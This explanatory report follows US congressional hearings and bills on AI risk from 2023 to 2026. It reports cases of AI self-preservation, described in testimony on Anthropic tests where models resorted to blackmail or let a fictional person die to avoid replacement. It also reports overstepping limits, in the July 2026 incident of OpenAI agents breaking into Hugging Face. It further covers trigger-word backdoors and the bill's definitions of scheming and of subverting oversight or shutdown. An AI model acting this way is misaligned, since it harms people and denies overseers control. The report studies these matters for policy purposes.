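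Altman testified with Lisa Su, head of the chipmaker AMD; Michael Intrator, head of the data center company CoreWeave; and Brad Smith of Microsoft. All four witnesses' companies sold AI or the equipment it runs on. The official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), lists 22 senators as attending.

In his opening statement, Cruz said the country faced "a fork in the road" and could either repeat the "light touch" that Congress had applied to the internet in the 1990s or copy Europe. He said that the American and European economies had been virtually identical in size in 1993, and that the American economy was now more than 50 per cent larger, which he credited almost entirely to technology and shale energy. He criticised President Biden's executive order on AI for treating the technology as "dangerous and opaque", and said that many in the industry had "foolishly"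 supported such rules. He used the comparison with Europe to argue that regulation has an economic cost, but did not discuss how much harm a serious AI accident might do.

Altman set aside his prepared remarks and did not mention any risk. He described learning to program in the attic of his childhood home in St. Louis. He said he had recently driven past the house, seen a light in the top window, and hoped a child was up there late at night playing with ChatGPT.

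Altman said more about AGI in his written statement. His co-founder Greg Brockman had testified at a 2016 hearing held by Cruz that AGI was probably 10 to 100 years away. Altman was now confident that OpenAI would reach it during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. He wrote that AGI would create "new risk areas" and that its full potential "won't be realized unless it's safe", but he did not say what the risks were. He expected the good to outweigh the bad by orders of magnitude.

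### From licensing to "disastrous"

Cruz asked the witnesses how harmful it would be if the United States followed Europe and created a "heavy handed prior approval" process for AI. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous." He said that AI companies need computing power, algorithms and data, and that rules restricting any of these could leave American companies with worse products than their foreign competitors. Smith agreed that requiring advance approval would slow innovation. In September 2023, he had called licensing "indispensable" for certain high-risk uses.

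The table compares what Altman told senators in 2023 with what he told them two years later.

| Subject | 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government approval | An agency should license models above a threshold of capabilities and be able to take the license away | Prior approval of the kind Cruz described would be "disastrous" |
| Safety standards | The law should require specific tests before release | Industry should work out standards first, and government could then adopt them |
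| Outside testing | The law should require independent audits | Outside testers are "a critical part" of OpenAI's process, and voluntary evaluations are useful |
| Arrival of AGI | Might take a long time | During President Trump's time in office |
| Dangers | "Significant harm to the world", self-copying models, biological agents | Unspecified "new risk areas", emotional reliance on chatbots, loss of privacy |

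Cruz's question was loaded, and Altman could fairly have answered that his 2023 licensing proposal covered only the most capable models and so was not what Cruz had described. He did not draw that distinction, and a license that a company needs before it can release a model is still a form of prior approval. None of the first sixteen senators to question the witnesses asked Altman what had happened to his proposal.

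Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii said he did not think anyone on the Democratic side was proposing European-style approval, and asked Altman whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said it was not and that some policy was good, but that he had learned more about "how the world works" and was now more afraid that regulation could go too far. He added that people want safe products, and that nobody who boards an airplane expects to do the safety testing personally.

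The airplane is a poor example for someone who opposes prior approval, because regulators certify airliners in advance. Altman himself had cited air travel in 2023 to support licensing. Schatz called the example excellent, then asked Smith about labels for AI-generated content.

When Altman asked for licenses in 2023, he told Hirono that they were meant for future systems. By his own forecast, those systems were now less than four years away, so his earlier reasons for licensing had become more pressing. He may have changed his mind for the reason he gave. He also had more to lose from delay, since more than 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and OpenAI had announced a $500 billion data center project. And he was answering a chairman who had just called industry support for regulation foolish. The transcript does not show which of these mattered most.

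Altman still opposed leaving everything to companies. He agreed with Klobuchar that rules should be stricter for riskier uses of AI. But when Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the ranking member, asked whether the country needed NIST to set standards, he was the only witness who did not say yes. "I do not think we need it," he said. "It can be helpful."

### What the senators asked in May

The article *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (Goldman, 2025) described the lawmakers as largely friendly and deferential. In 2023, Blumenthal had asked Altman about his biggest nightmare, whereas in 2025 John Curtis of Utah asked him what would attract an OpenAI data center to his state. Eric Schmitt of Missouri hoped Altman would invest in St. Louis, and Tammy Duckworth of Illinois offered the witnesses personal tours of her state's national laboratories.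 Most questions concerned electricity, building permits, chips, exports and research funding.

None of the first sixteen questioners asked about extinction or about losing control of AI. Tim Sheehy of Montana, who went first, joked about the rogue machines of the *Terminator* films, saying the testimony helped him "sleep better at night worried about Terminator and Skynet" now that he knew the witnesses were "behind the wheel". No witness had warned of such machines, so he was mocking a general fear rather than anyone's testimony. He then asked each witness for five words on what they needed from government to win the race, and Smith's first answer was "More electricians". Sheehy did worry seriously that a group outside any government could win the race and "wield more power than anyone else", but he was worried about who would control AI and assumed that someone would.

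Klobuchar quoted the columnist David Brooks, who found AI hard to write about because nobody could know whether it was leading to heaven or hell. She wanted rules to make heaven more likely, and the dangers she mentioned were scams and people who want to do harm. Cruz later answered with a law professor's old joke that heaven has no law, while hell has nothing but law and meticulous due process. Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware said people should watch out "that technology does not take over the human". She listed this concern alongside ethics and scams, then asked about OpenAI's corporate structure.

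After the 2023 forums, Todd Young of Indiana accepted that there was a small chance of disaster. In May 2025, he called AI a matter of national and economic security and asked how American standards could help spread American values, but he did not mention disaster.

Altman raised two dangers without being asked about them directly. After Bernie Moreno of Ohio asked how to protect children, Altman added that people were turning to AI for life advice and emotional support and that companies needed to watch this carefully. He also warned Jerry Moran of Kansas that AI systems would learn a great deal about people over their lives, and predicted that privacy would become one of the most important issues with AI.

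Senators and witnesses talked constantly about a race but seldom defined it. Asked who was winning, Smith said the deciding factor would be whose technology the rest of the world adopted. China has 18 per cent of the world's people and the United States 4 per cent, so the winner would be whoever supplied the other 78 per cent. Andy Kim of New Jersey asked Altman whether that was the right way to frame it, and Altman said he wanted the whole world to use American chips and services such as ChatGPT.

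The witnesses who had warned Congress of extinction were worried about a race to build machines more capable than people. That differs from a race for customers, in which the loser has a smaller market and less influence, and a dangerous product mainly hurts the company that sells it.

### Two races with China

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled leading American ones. The House Science Committee's research subcommittee held a hearing on the company on April 8. The R Street Institute, which employed one of the witnesses, reported in *Testimony in Review* that lawmakers there stressed the danger that DeepSeek might collect Americans' data and pass it to the Chinese government.

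The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held its own hearing on June 25. It planned to examine how America could "outpace authoritarian regimes", according to the committee's *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025). The chairman, John Moolenaar of Michigan, told members that they were "in a new Cold War". Most questions fitted that theme, but several members also asked about AI that nobody controls. The quotations below come from the committee's transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025).

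Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official then at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told the committee that the United States was in two races. The first was the familiar competition for economic, military and political advantage, with AI as a new tool. The second was the race towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such a system whichever country built it. He wanted the government to measure that risk in a classified testing program and, if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, to hold a narrow dialogue with China about limits that each side could verify.

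Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, testified that America could win the race to build powerful AI, but that winning was "a necessary but not sufficient achievement" because "we have to get safety right" (Clark, 2025, *Testimony of Jack Clark*). He thought companies could build the equivalent of "a country of geniuses in a data center" by late 2026 or early 2027.

Thomas Mahnken, a defense strategist, stressed how uncertain all of this was. He saw two ways for the United States to lose. It could carelessly let China steal its inventions, or it could "take counsel of our fears" and slow down until China overtook it.

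### The members who asked about control

Fourteen members asked questions. The table lists the seven whose questions dealt most directly with superintelligence, loss of control or the trade-off between safety and speed.

| Member | What the member said or asked | What the witnesses answered |
|---|---|---|
| Raja Krishnamoorthi (D), ranking member | Warned of "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control" | Clark confirmed that a model had let a person die in an extreme test |
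| Neal Dunn (R) | Asked about a model that resorted to blackmail: "Should I be worried, and if not, why not?" | Clark said no, because companies study such behavior and publish the results |
| Seth Moulton (D) | Wanted "a Geneva convention-like agreement" on the most extreme uses | Mahnken said the world was very far from one; Beall wanted it to cover superintelligence |
| Dusty Johnson (R) | Thought that "safety and speed are conflicting values" | Clark disagreed; Mahnken agreed |
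| Ritchie Torres (D) | Wanted to win "the race for artificial superintelligence" | Clark said that the Manhattan Project was only partly a good model |
| Jill Tokuda (D) | Asked about "a loss of control by any nation-state, including our own" | Her time ran out, and she asked for written answers |
| Nathaniel Moran (R) | Expected AI to improve itself "in ways sometimes that we can't control" | Beall called self-improvement the point where the danger starts |

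Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix*, a film in which the last humans fight machines that have taken over. He wanted Congress to treat the scene as a "wake-up call", whereas Sheehy had used a film to make light of the fear. Krishnamoorthi then said that China was trying to dominate AGI, which would "inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us". This combined two different dangers, since machines that had escaped human control would not be working for Beijing. He separated them again by saying that nobody should release AGI, American or Chinese, "until we know it is safe".

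He also pressed Clark about a recent Anthropic experiment. Researchers had told a model they called Alex that a man named Kyle wanted to replace it, then gave it a chance to let Kyle die. Krishnamoorthi asked whether the model had, in effect, killed Kyle to save itself. Clark said Anthropic deliberately put models in extreme situations to study what they did. Krishnamoorthi said, "So the answer is yes," and Clark replied, "Correct."

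Dunn, a Florida Republican and surgeon, asked about the test in which Anthropic's Claude tried blackmail to avoid being replaced. Clark had told the committee that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly in such tests, and that nobody had yet seen it happen in the real world. Clark told Dunn not to worry, because companies were publishing this research. Publication usefully alerts others to a fault but does not correct it.

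Clark then said that the severe risks might come from Chinese models, and that the public would not hear about such behavior in them. Dunn, who had begun with an American model that defied its American makers, turned to Chinese sabotage and asked whether a Chinese model might behave well for six months and then change. Clark said that developers could train a model to act normally until it met a trigger word, and that one of Anthropic's teams would need about a month to check a model for this. Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better."

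Moran, a Texas Republican, gave the most accurate account of the technical problem. He explained that programmers used to write the rules a system follows, but an AI system in effect writes its own. He also said that AI might soon do its own research and development. Clark said that if a system occasionally tries blackmail, nobody would want it to design its successor. Beall added, as Bourgon had in 2023, that developers do not understand the systems they produce.

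Moran also asked what red line the Chinese must not cross. Beall drew it at an AGI-level system that could build its own successors. That line would apply equally to a laboratory in California. Moran "absolutely" agreed with it, then said the country had to win the race, but he did not say what should happen if an American company reached the line first.

Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, called AI "a race for control and governance" as well as for speed. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether a failure in any country, including the United States, could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Clark's written answers, dated September 10, include replies to Moulton and to Haley Stevens of Michigan but not to Tokuda.

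In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, thezvi quotes Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst, calling this the most serious discussion of AGI in the history of Congress. It was certainly broader than the July 2023 hearing, because two Republicans and two Democrats pursued the witnesses' warning about control, whereas only Blumenthal had done so in 2023. It was also shallower, because these members had five minutes each and Blumenthal had had several rounds. Nobody repeated Tokuda's question after her time ran out, although Moran and Khanna had yet to take their turns.

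### The argument for speed

The best case for moving quickly rests on the premises that AI is dangerous and that China will keep building it regardless of what the United States does. If so, American caution would make it more likely that the most powerful system belongs to a government that cares less about safety and civil liberties, without preventing dangerous AI. Mahnken suspected that nobody in China was holding a parallel conversation about the risks.

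Clark later gave Stevens evidence on safeguards. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese company DeepSeek, put 24 expert questions about biological weapons to an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 model, which refused to answer four. Two of Anthropic's Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12, but still answered about half of the questions. Anthropic concluded that R1 did not create materially new risks to national security.

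Speed also matters more when the lead is small. Anthropic estimated that R1 had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to six. At the May hearing, Altman complained that European rules put users there some months behind everyone else. If American companies led by six months and had to wait four months for approval, most of the lead might disappear. But a rule that delays a product's release does not stop a company from using the model internally or training the next one, so it would hurt sales more than research.

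Torres, a New York Democrat, went further than anyone else on the committee. He compared the contest with China to the race with Nazi Germany for the atomic bomb and wanted the United States to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. He thought the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century and set the rules for everyone else. Beall had just told the committee that people might be unable to control such a system. Torres did not dispute this or ask about it, and spent most of his remaining time on electricity.

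The comparison with the bomb assumes that the country that wins the race can decide when to use the technology. An atomic bomb does not act on its own, but a superintelligent machine, as Bengio and Russell had described it in 2023, might act against the country that built it.

### The argument for caution

People who fear loss of control draw the opposite conclusion from the rivalry. They argue that if neither country knows how to control a superintelligent machine, both lose if either builds one, so each has a selfish reason to want the other to be careful. Racing makes an accident more likely because each side cuts its testing short to stay ahead.

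Some invented numbers show why the other country's behavior matters so much. Suppose that each country builds one such system, that each system has a 10 per cent chance of escaping control, and that the two risks are independent. The chance that at least one escapes is

1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.19, or 19 per cent.

If the United States alone takes enough care to cut its own risk to 1 per cent, the total falls to about 11 per cent, and most of the remaining risk comes from China. If both countries do so, the total falls to about 2 per cent, which is why Beall wanted talks as well as tests.

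An international agreement on AI would be hard to reach and even harder to verify. Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked Mahnken which rules should be non-negotiable in such an agreement, and Mahnken said AI was still too uncertain for anybody to know. In written answers to Moulton, Clark recommended keeping humans involved in high-risk decisions and testing models for threats to national security. He did not propose an agreement with China to hold back superintelligence. He wanted stronger limits on chip exports first, partly because they would preserve America's bargaining position.

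Export limits appeal to advocates of speed because they hinder a rival, and to advocates of caution because they give the United States more time. Beall pointed out that the gap between the two countries is what matters in a race, so the United States could take more care and still keep its lead by slowing China down. The two groups would disagree about how to use that time, and using all of it to build more capable systems would not make the country any safer.

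Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members, but he wanted to know how far getting safety right would hurt America's chances of winning the AI race. Clark replied that there had been no trade-off so far. He said that seat belts and airbags had helped sell cars, and that safety would help sell AI too. The Fox Business headline *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* came from this exchange.

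That is true of faults that customers notice. A driver buys airbags for his own protection. A company that spends a year making sure its system cannot escape control protects everybody, including people who bought from a competitor, so the market rewards it much less. Clark seemed less certain later in the hearing. When Ro Khanna of California asked whether outside checks should be mandatory for high-risk AI, Clark said the question illustrated the challenge of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible". He thought it was too early to decide, and that government and industry should first agree on the tests, ideally within a year. In July 2023, Amodei had asked the Senate for mandatory tests before release. Anthropic still talked about the danger much more openly than OpenAI did, but it too was now asking Congress for less.

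The two sides disagree about whether the winner would control what it had built. If American engineers can keep a superintelligent system obedient, building it before China does matters enormously and a delay could be a serious mistake, but otherwise it hardly matters who finishes first. Clark's tests showed that developers could not yet rely on their models to accept being replaced, though he described those models as far weaker than the ones he expected by early 2027. Members who wanted to race at full speed did not explain why developers would have solved the problem by then.

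### Harm to children and a Chinese hacking campaign

The race with China was a weaker argument against rules to protect children than against other AI rules. Even at Cruz's hearing on removing regulatory barriers, Moreno, an Ohio Republican, asked Altman to help design protections for children early. Moreno was wary of excessive regulation, but he did not want AI to go wrong in the way that social media and the early internet had. Altman did not object and said he did not want his own child's best friend to be an AI bot.

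On September 16, 2025, Hawley chaired a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on the harms of AI chatbots. Parents testified about children who had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. The witnesses had no commercial interest and described harm to particular children who used existing products, so the senators did not have to judge forecasts or arguments about machines that had not been built. Clark's blackmail test also involved a real product, but its victim was fictional.

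In June, Clark told the select committee about the blackmail test, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China." But in November, Anthropic, which had told Congress about its safeguards, reported that hackers working for the Chinese state had used its American model, Claude, to carry out much of an espionage campaign. An Anthropic witness testified before subcommittees of the House Homeland Security Committee the next month.

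## Which claims reached bills and official reports

Members of Congress turned parts of this testimony into frameworks, reports and bills, which covered weapons earlier than loss of control. In April 2024, senators proposed federal rules against AI-assisted biological weapons. In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that separately defined loss of control, two years after they had heard Bengio and Russell explain the problem.

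### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley published their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* in September 2023, about six weeks after that hearing. The copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and proposals, has five paragraphs and does not mention extinction, loss of control or biological weapons.

The two senators wanted an independent body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a license, a company would have to manage risks, test its models before release and report harmful incidents. The harms the senators named included violations of privacy and civil rights, sexual deepfakes, child abuse images and election interference. They also wanted the new body to track AI's effect on jobs, which Blumenthal had described in May as his own nightmare.

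The phrase "safety brakes" carried over from the July hearing to the framework, but with a different meaning. At the hearing, Blumenthal asked whether the law should require safety brakes, meaning a way to shut an AI system down. In the framework, the phrase appears under the protection of consumers and children, and the examples are telling people when AI makes a decision about them and letting them ask for a human review.

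The senators did not limit what the tests would cover, so a regulator could have used them to look for biological or autonomous capabilities, but the framework did not require it to do so.

*Senator Blumenthal Week In Review* (2023), from Sen. Richard Blumenthal's office, presented the framework as following hearings with leaders from industry and universities, including OpenAI. The hearings probably had some influence, but no source ties any provision to a particular witness. Altman was not the only advocate of licensing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that in June 2023 its own director had raised with the House Science Committee the idea of an agency to license AI software.

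Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). He was confident that Congress would regulate AI, saying in September that "the only question is how soon and what?" in remarks his office published as *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. A year later, AGORA still listed the framework as a proposal.

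### Rules against weapons only

Four other senators took up misuse in much more detail. Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island and independent Angus King of Maine wrote to the hosts of the AI Insight Forums on April 16, 2024. In their letter, posted on a U.S. Senate website, they listed disinformation, fraud, bias, privacy, elections and jobs as problems others were working on. They asked for an additional framework against four "extreme risks": the use of AI to develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons.

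The senators quoted Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, who had told the Senate energy committee that a small group working in secret could use AI to develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. Their footnotes also cite Jeff Alstott for the point that the government might lack the legal powers to respond, Casagrande's statement to the doomsday forum, and the paper on the MIT student experiment that Russell had described in July 2023. The senators did not cite Russell himself, or Altman, Amodei, Bengio or Bourgon.

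Romney's warnings about AI's danger to humanity were about people using it to do harm. At a Senate hearing, he asked how to keep "the world's worst actors" from getting a technology they could use to threaten humanity (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Romney Leads Senate Hearing on Addressing Potential Threats Posed by AI*). When he and three other senators announced their framework, he said AI carried enormous risks to "our humanity at large" and that the aim was to stop adversaries and bad actors from misusing it (Office of Sen. Jack Reed, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*).

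The framework would have covered only future models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations in total. Developers would have had to notify a federal body before training such a model, protect it from theft, and obtain a license before release. The license would have depended only on safeguards against the four kinds of weapon. It could have allowed open release of a low-risk model and limited a riskier one to vetted customers.

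MIRI, the nonprofit that Bourgon runs, thought the framework left out half of the problem. Its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) praised the senators but asked them to add the risk that people might fail to control autonomous systems, which could cause a catastrophe even if their users meant well. MIRI's full comments (2024) referred the senators to Bourgon's statement for the doomsday forum.

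The senators did not follow this advice. On December 19, 2024, they and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill added radiological weapons to the list and barred the government from requiring tests for any other risk. A system that resisted being turned off would have passed these tests if it gave no help with weapons. The bill addressed other dangers only through a study of "unforeseen challenges and new risks", which a new AI Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce would conduct every two years.

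The bill also replaced the license with a weaker check. A developer would test its own model using a method the office had designed and send in the results. The office could then open a review of up to 90 days and could ban the model's release if the safeguards were insufficient. Anyone who knowingly released a banned model could go to prison for up to ten years.

The office would compare each model with a baseline, defined as what a person could do without access to a model covered by the bill. This was a sensible answer to the objection that dangerous information is already online, since only the additional danger would count. But the baseline would include what a person could do with smaller models below the 10²⁶ threshold. As those models improved, the baseline would rise, and a new model could look safer without being any less dangerous.

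Owners of large data centers would have to report them, starting at a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. The smallest such center, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the bill's threshold for a model in

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 12 days.

Like the letter, the bill has a documented link to testimony, since its findings cite the September 2023 hearing at which Alstott testified. Supporters sometimes described the bill more broadly than its wording allows. In *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, MacKenzie wrote that it would guard against "misuse and misalignment", but the bill covers misalignment (an AI system with goals its makers did not intend) only where it leads to one of the listed weapons.

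The sponsors introduced the bill two weeks before the 118th Congress ended and Romney retired, so the committee had almost no time to consider it. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists it as defunct.

### The Senate roadmap and the House report

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, whose four members hosted the Insight Forums, published its roadmap in May 2024. In the introduction, the members listed "the threat of potential doomsday scenarios" among the concerns that had brought them together. They did not say what the scenarios were, and the phrase does not appear in their recommendations.

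The roadmap came closest to the witnesses' larger warnings in a passage on AGI in its national security section. The senators noted that people disagreed about what AGI was. They asked committees to work with experts to define it, estimate how likely it was and how large the risks would be, and then write a suitable policy. Omaar and Young had both wanted better definitions and measurements, but the senators did not say whose idea this was.

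In its May 2024 roadmap, the Senate AI Working Group wrote that AI could increase the risk from biological weapons. The group called for funding for agencies to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It also asked committees to consider the recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology.

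On testing, the senators used their roadmap to encourage companies not to release systems that failed to meet industry standards. Bengio and Russell had told the same senators that developers should have to prove their systems safe, but the senators left it to committees to work out when the government should require an evaluation before release.

The recommendations on present harms were more definite. The senators supported a comprehensive privacy law and asked committees to write legislation on AI-generated child abuse images and to consider banning social scoring, in which a government rates its citizens' behaviour. They also recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI innovation.

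Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) reported that the roadmap had "largely sidestepped" the threat to humanity. It found one mention of existential risk in the roadmap and related material, a remark that some participants in one forum were "quite concerned" about severe harm. The article missed the doomsday phrase in the introduction, but one undefined phrase in 20 pages of policy does not weaken its finding much.

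Roll Call suggested that senators might be playing down the risk because parts of the industry, such as IBM, called it exaggerated. An IBM vice president said Montgomery had told one of Schumer's forums that she did not think AI was an existential risk. IBM and its subsidiaries spent $5.6 million on lobbying about AI and other matters in 2023. This shows that the company had the means and motive to influence Congress, but not that it changed the roadmap, which also had to satisfy hosts who disagreed with one another.

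The House produced its own report seven months later. Obernolte chaired the task force that wrote it, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, was co-chair. Lieu had signed the May 2023 statement on extinction. In June 2024, he told Roll Call that he remained concerned about existential risks but that members were "still gathering data" on how to stop AI from giving instructions for chemical or biological weapons. He and Sara Jacobs, another California Democrat, had also added a provision to a defence bill requiring a human in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

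The task force published its report on December 17, 2024. It contains 66 findings and 89 recommendations (Iyer and Hendrix, *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*, 2024). *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) described the report's focus as the global race for leadership in AI.

The Center for AI Policy welcomed several of the recommendations but complained that the word "catastrophic" appeared only once in 273 pages, in a footnote. It said the report did not discuss AI agents escaping human control. It also objected to the passage on weapons, which it read as assuming that AI would never be able to coach terrorists effectively. The group campaigns for rules against catastrophic risk, and a word count can miss a danger described in other terms. Even so, the report apparently did not discuss loss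 of control, the danger Bengio and Russell had described, although one of its co-leaders had signed the extinction statement.

### Whistleblowers and the vote on state laws

Toner pointed out in September 2024 that whistleblower laws offer little protection to AI company staff who report dangerous but legal practices. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect AI workers who report a violation of federal law or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. A company could not use an employment agreement to take these rights away.

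The bill would close the gap Toner described and help people like Saunders, who said OpenAI had tied departing employees' equity to their silence. Hawley, Klobuchar and Blackburn, who had all asked questions at that hearing, co-sponsored the bill, and Obernolte led the House version. The bill clearly resembles the testimony, but it is not certain that the testimony influenced it. The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from an older law that protects federal employees, and journalists had reported on OpenAI's agreements months before the hearing.

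The bill does not mention extinction or loss of control, but an engineer who believed that a model was escaping its operators could still use it. So could an engineer who found a security flaw unrelated to catastrophe. The Senate referred the bill to a committee in May 2025.

That summer, Republicans tried to stop states from regulating AI. The House had put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into President Trump's tax and spending bill, and Cruz drafted a Senate version that tied the ban to federal broadband money. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for Blackburn's amendment to remove the ban. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against it.

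Catastrophic risk was at most a minor theme in the public argument. Blackburn objected that the ban would let technology companies exploit children, artists and conservatives, and said Congress should pass its own protections before blocking those of the states. Others defended states' rights. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, came closer to the witnesses' concern when she said nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years.

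The lopsided result is weak evidence of how senators viewed any of these dangers, because Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once it was clear he had lost.

### How Hawley and Blumenthal defined loss of control

On September 29, 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). A company that refused would pay at least $1 million a day and could not release its system.

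A company whose system did badly in the tests could still release it. PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that developers could not release a model until it met the program's criteria, but the bill requires only that they participate and provide information. The bill also defines release as giving outsiders access, so the ban on release would apply too late if a system escaped control while its developer was training it or using it internally.

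The program would look for "adverse AI incidents", and a "loss-of-control scenario" is first on the list. An AI system meets the definition if it does any one of seven things:

- acts against its instructions or programming
- departs from rules its operators have set
- changes its own rules or safety limits without permission
- operates beyond its intended scope
- pursues goals its designers did not intend
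- subverts oversight or shutdown
- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity.

Several of these items resemble what witnesses had told the same two senators. Bengio explained in July 2023 why a capable system might resist being turned off, which is the sixth item. Russell's King Midas problem fits the fifth item rather than the first, because Midas got exactly what he asked for.

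The bill separately defines "scheming behavior" as deceiving designers or operators, for example by hiding a system's true capabilities and objectives. In September 2024, Saunders had warned of systems that hide misbehaviour until release, and Mitchell had warned of a model that gives false accounts of its actions. The bill also directs the Energy Department to report on self-replication, a danger Altman had mentioned to Kennedy in May 2023.

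The bill's definition omits the witnesses' central claim, that people might be unable to regain control. A system meets the definition even if its operator can correct it in a second. Read literally, the definition covers a chatbot that writes 120 words when asked for 100, because the chatbot has acted against its instructions. On that reading, a loss-of-control scenario is almost certain for every model, and Congress would learn very little from the program's estimates of how likely one is. The department would probably have to concentrate on the more serious items or set its own threshold.

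The definition is also too narrow because it leaves out a scenario Bengio and Toner had described, in which people gradually hand decisions over to machines that might all do exactly what their operators tell them.

The bill's sponsors had heard Bengio, Russell, Saunders and Mitchell in person, so the testimony could plausibly have influenced this wording, but no source shows that it did. The bill has no findings or footnotes and names no witness. By September 2025 the ideas were also available elsewhere, including in the blackmail tests that Clark had described to a House committee in June.

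This bill refers to "existential threats to humanity" rather than extinction, and the senators did not define the phrase. The program would help Congress determine whether AI could pose such threats. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the department would have to propose ways to prevent or manage it, including "potential nationalization". The bill defines superintelligence as requiring the ability to change itself in ways that might escape human oversight, so a machine far more intelligent than people but reliably obedient would not qualify.

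The bill refers to "weaponization" by foreign adversaries and terrorists but does not mention biological weapons, one of the five dangers covered by the Romney bill nine months earlier. It also counts damage to civil liberties, economic competition and labor markets as an adverse incident. Hawley raised corporate power and workers in July 2023, when he did not take up the witnesses' warnings about machines.

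According to congressional records, the bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chaired. PYMNTS reported that it conflicted with White House AI policy. In June 2026, wtfvote.us, a small website that tracks bills, still listed the referral as the last action.

### The measures compared

The table also includes a House bill from July 2026. For the House task force report, the entries on extinction, loss of control and weapons rely on the Center for AI Policy's account.

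| Measure | Extinction | Loss of control | Biological and other weapons | Present harms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework, September 2023 | Not named | Not named | Not named | Privacy, civil rights, deepfakes, child abuse images, elections | Still a proposal in September 2024 |
| Romney-Reed-Moran-King framework, April 2024 | Not named | Not named | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear | Acknowledged, left to other proposals | Became the December 2024 bill |
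| Senate roadmap, May 2024 | "Doomsday scenarios", undefined | Not named, but asks for a study of AGI's risks | Biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear | Covered at length | Left to committees |
| House task force report, December 2024 | "Catastrophic" only in a footnote | Not discussed | Discussed, but played down | Chapters on privacy, civil rights and fake content | Advice only |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | Not named | Excluded from required tests | The same four, plus radiological | Not covered | Lapsed in January 2025 |
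| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, May 2025 | Not named | Not named | Not named | Protects reports of lawbreaking and serious danger of any kind | Referred to committee |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | "Existential threats to humanity" | Defined in seven parts | "Weaponization" by adversaries | Jobs, competition, civil liberties | In committee in June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Not in its definition of catastrophic risk | Named as a safety incident | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, cyber | Not in its definition of catastrophic risk | Not law by early September 2026 |

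### Members' reactions in 2026

*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a roundtable on AI that a House Oversight subcommittee held on April 16, 2026. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded the think tank where Omaar worked, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He added that the government should seriously fund safety research because people needed to know much more about how the models work.

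Other members asked about pornographic fakes, sensitive government data and energy use. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared one company's automated factories to *Star Trek* and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to set guardrails, and imagined that in ten years "the house is on fire".

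In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which employed Mitchell when she testified. Dally had told senators in 2023 that people would always decide how much power to give AI, but nobody at OpenAI had decided to attack Hugging Face.

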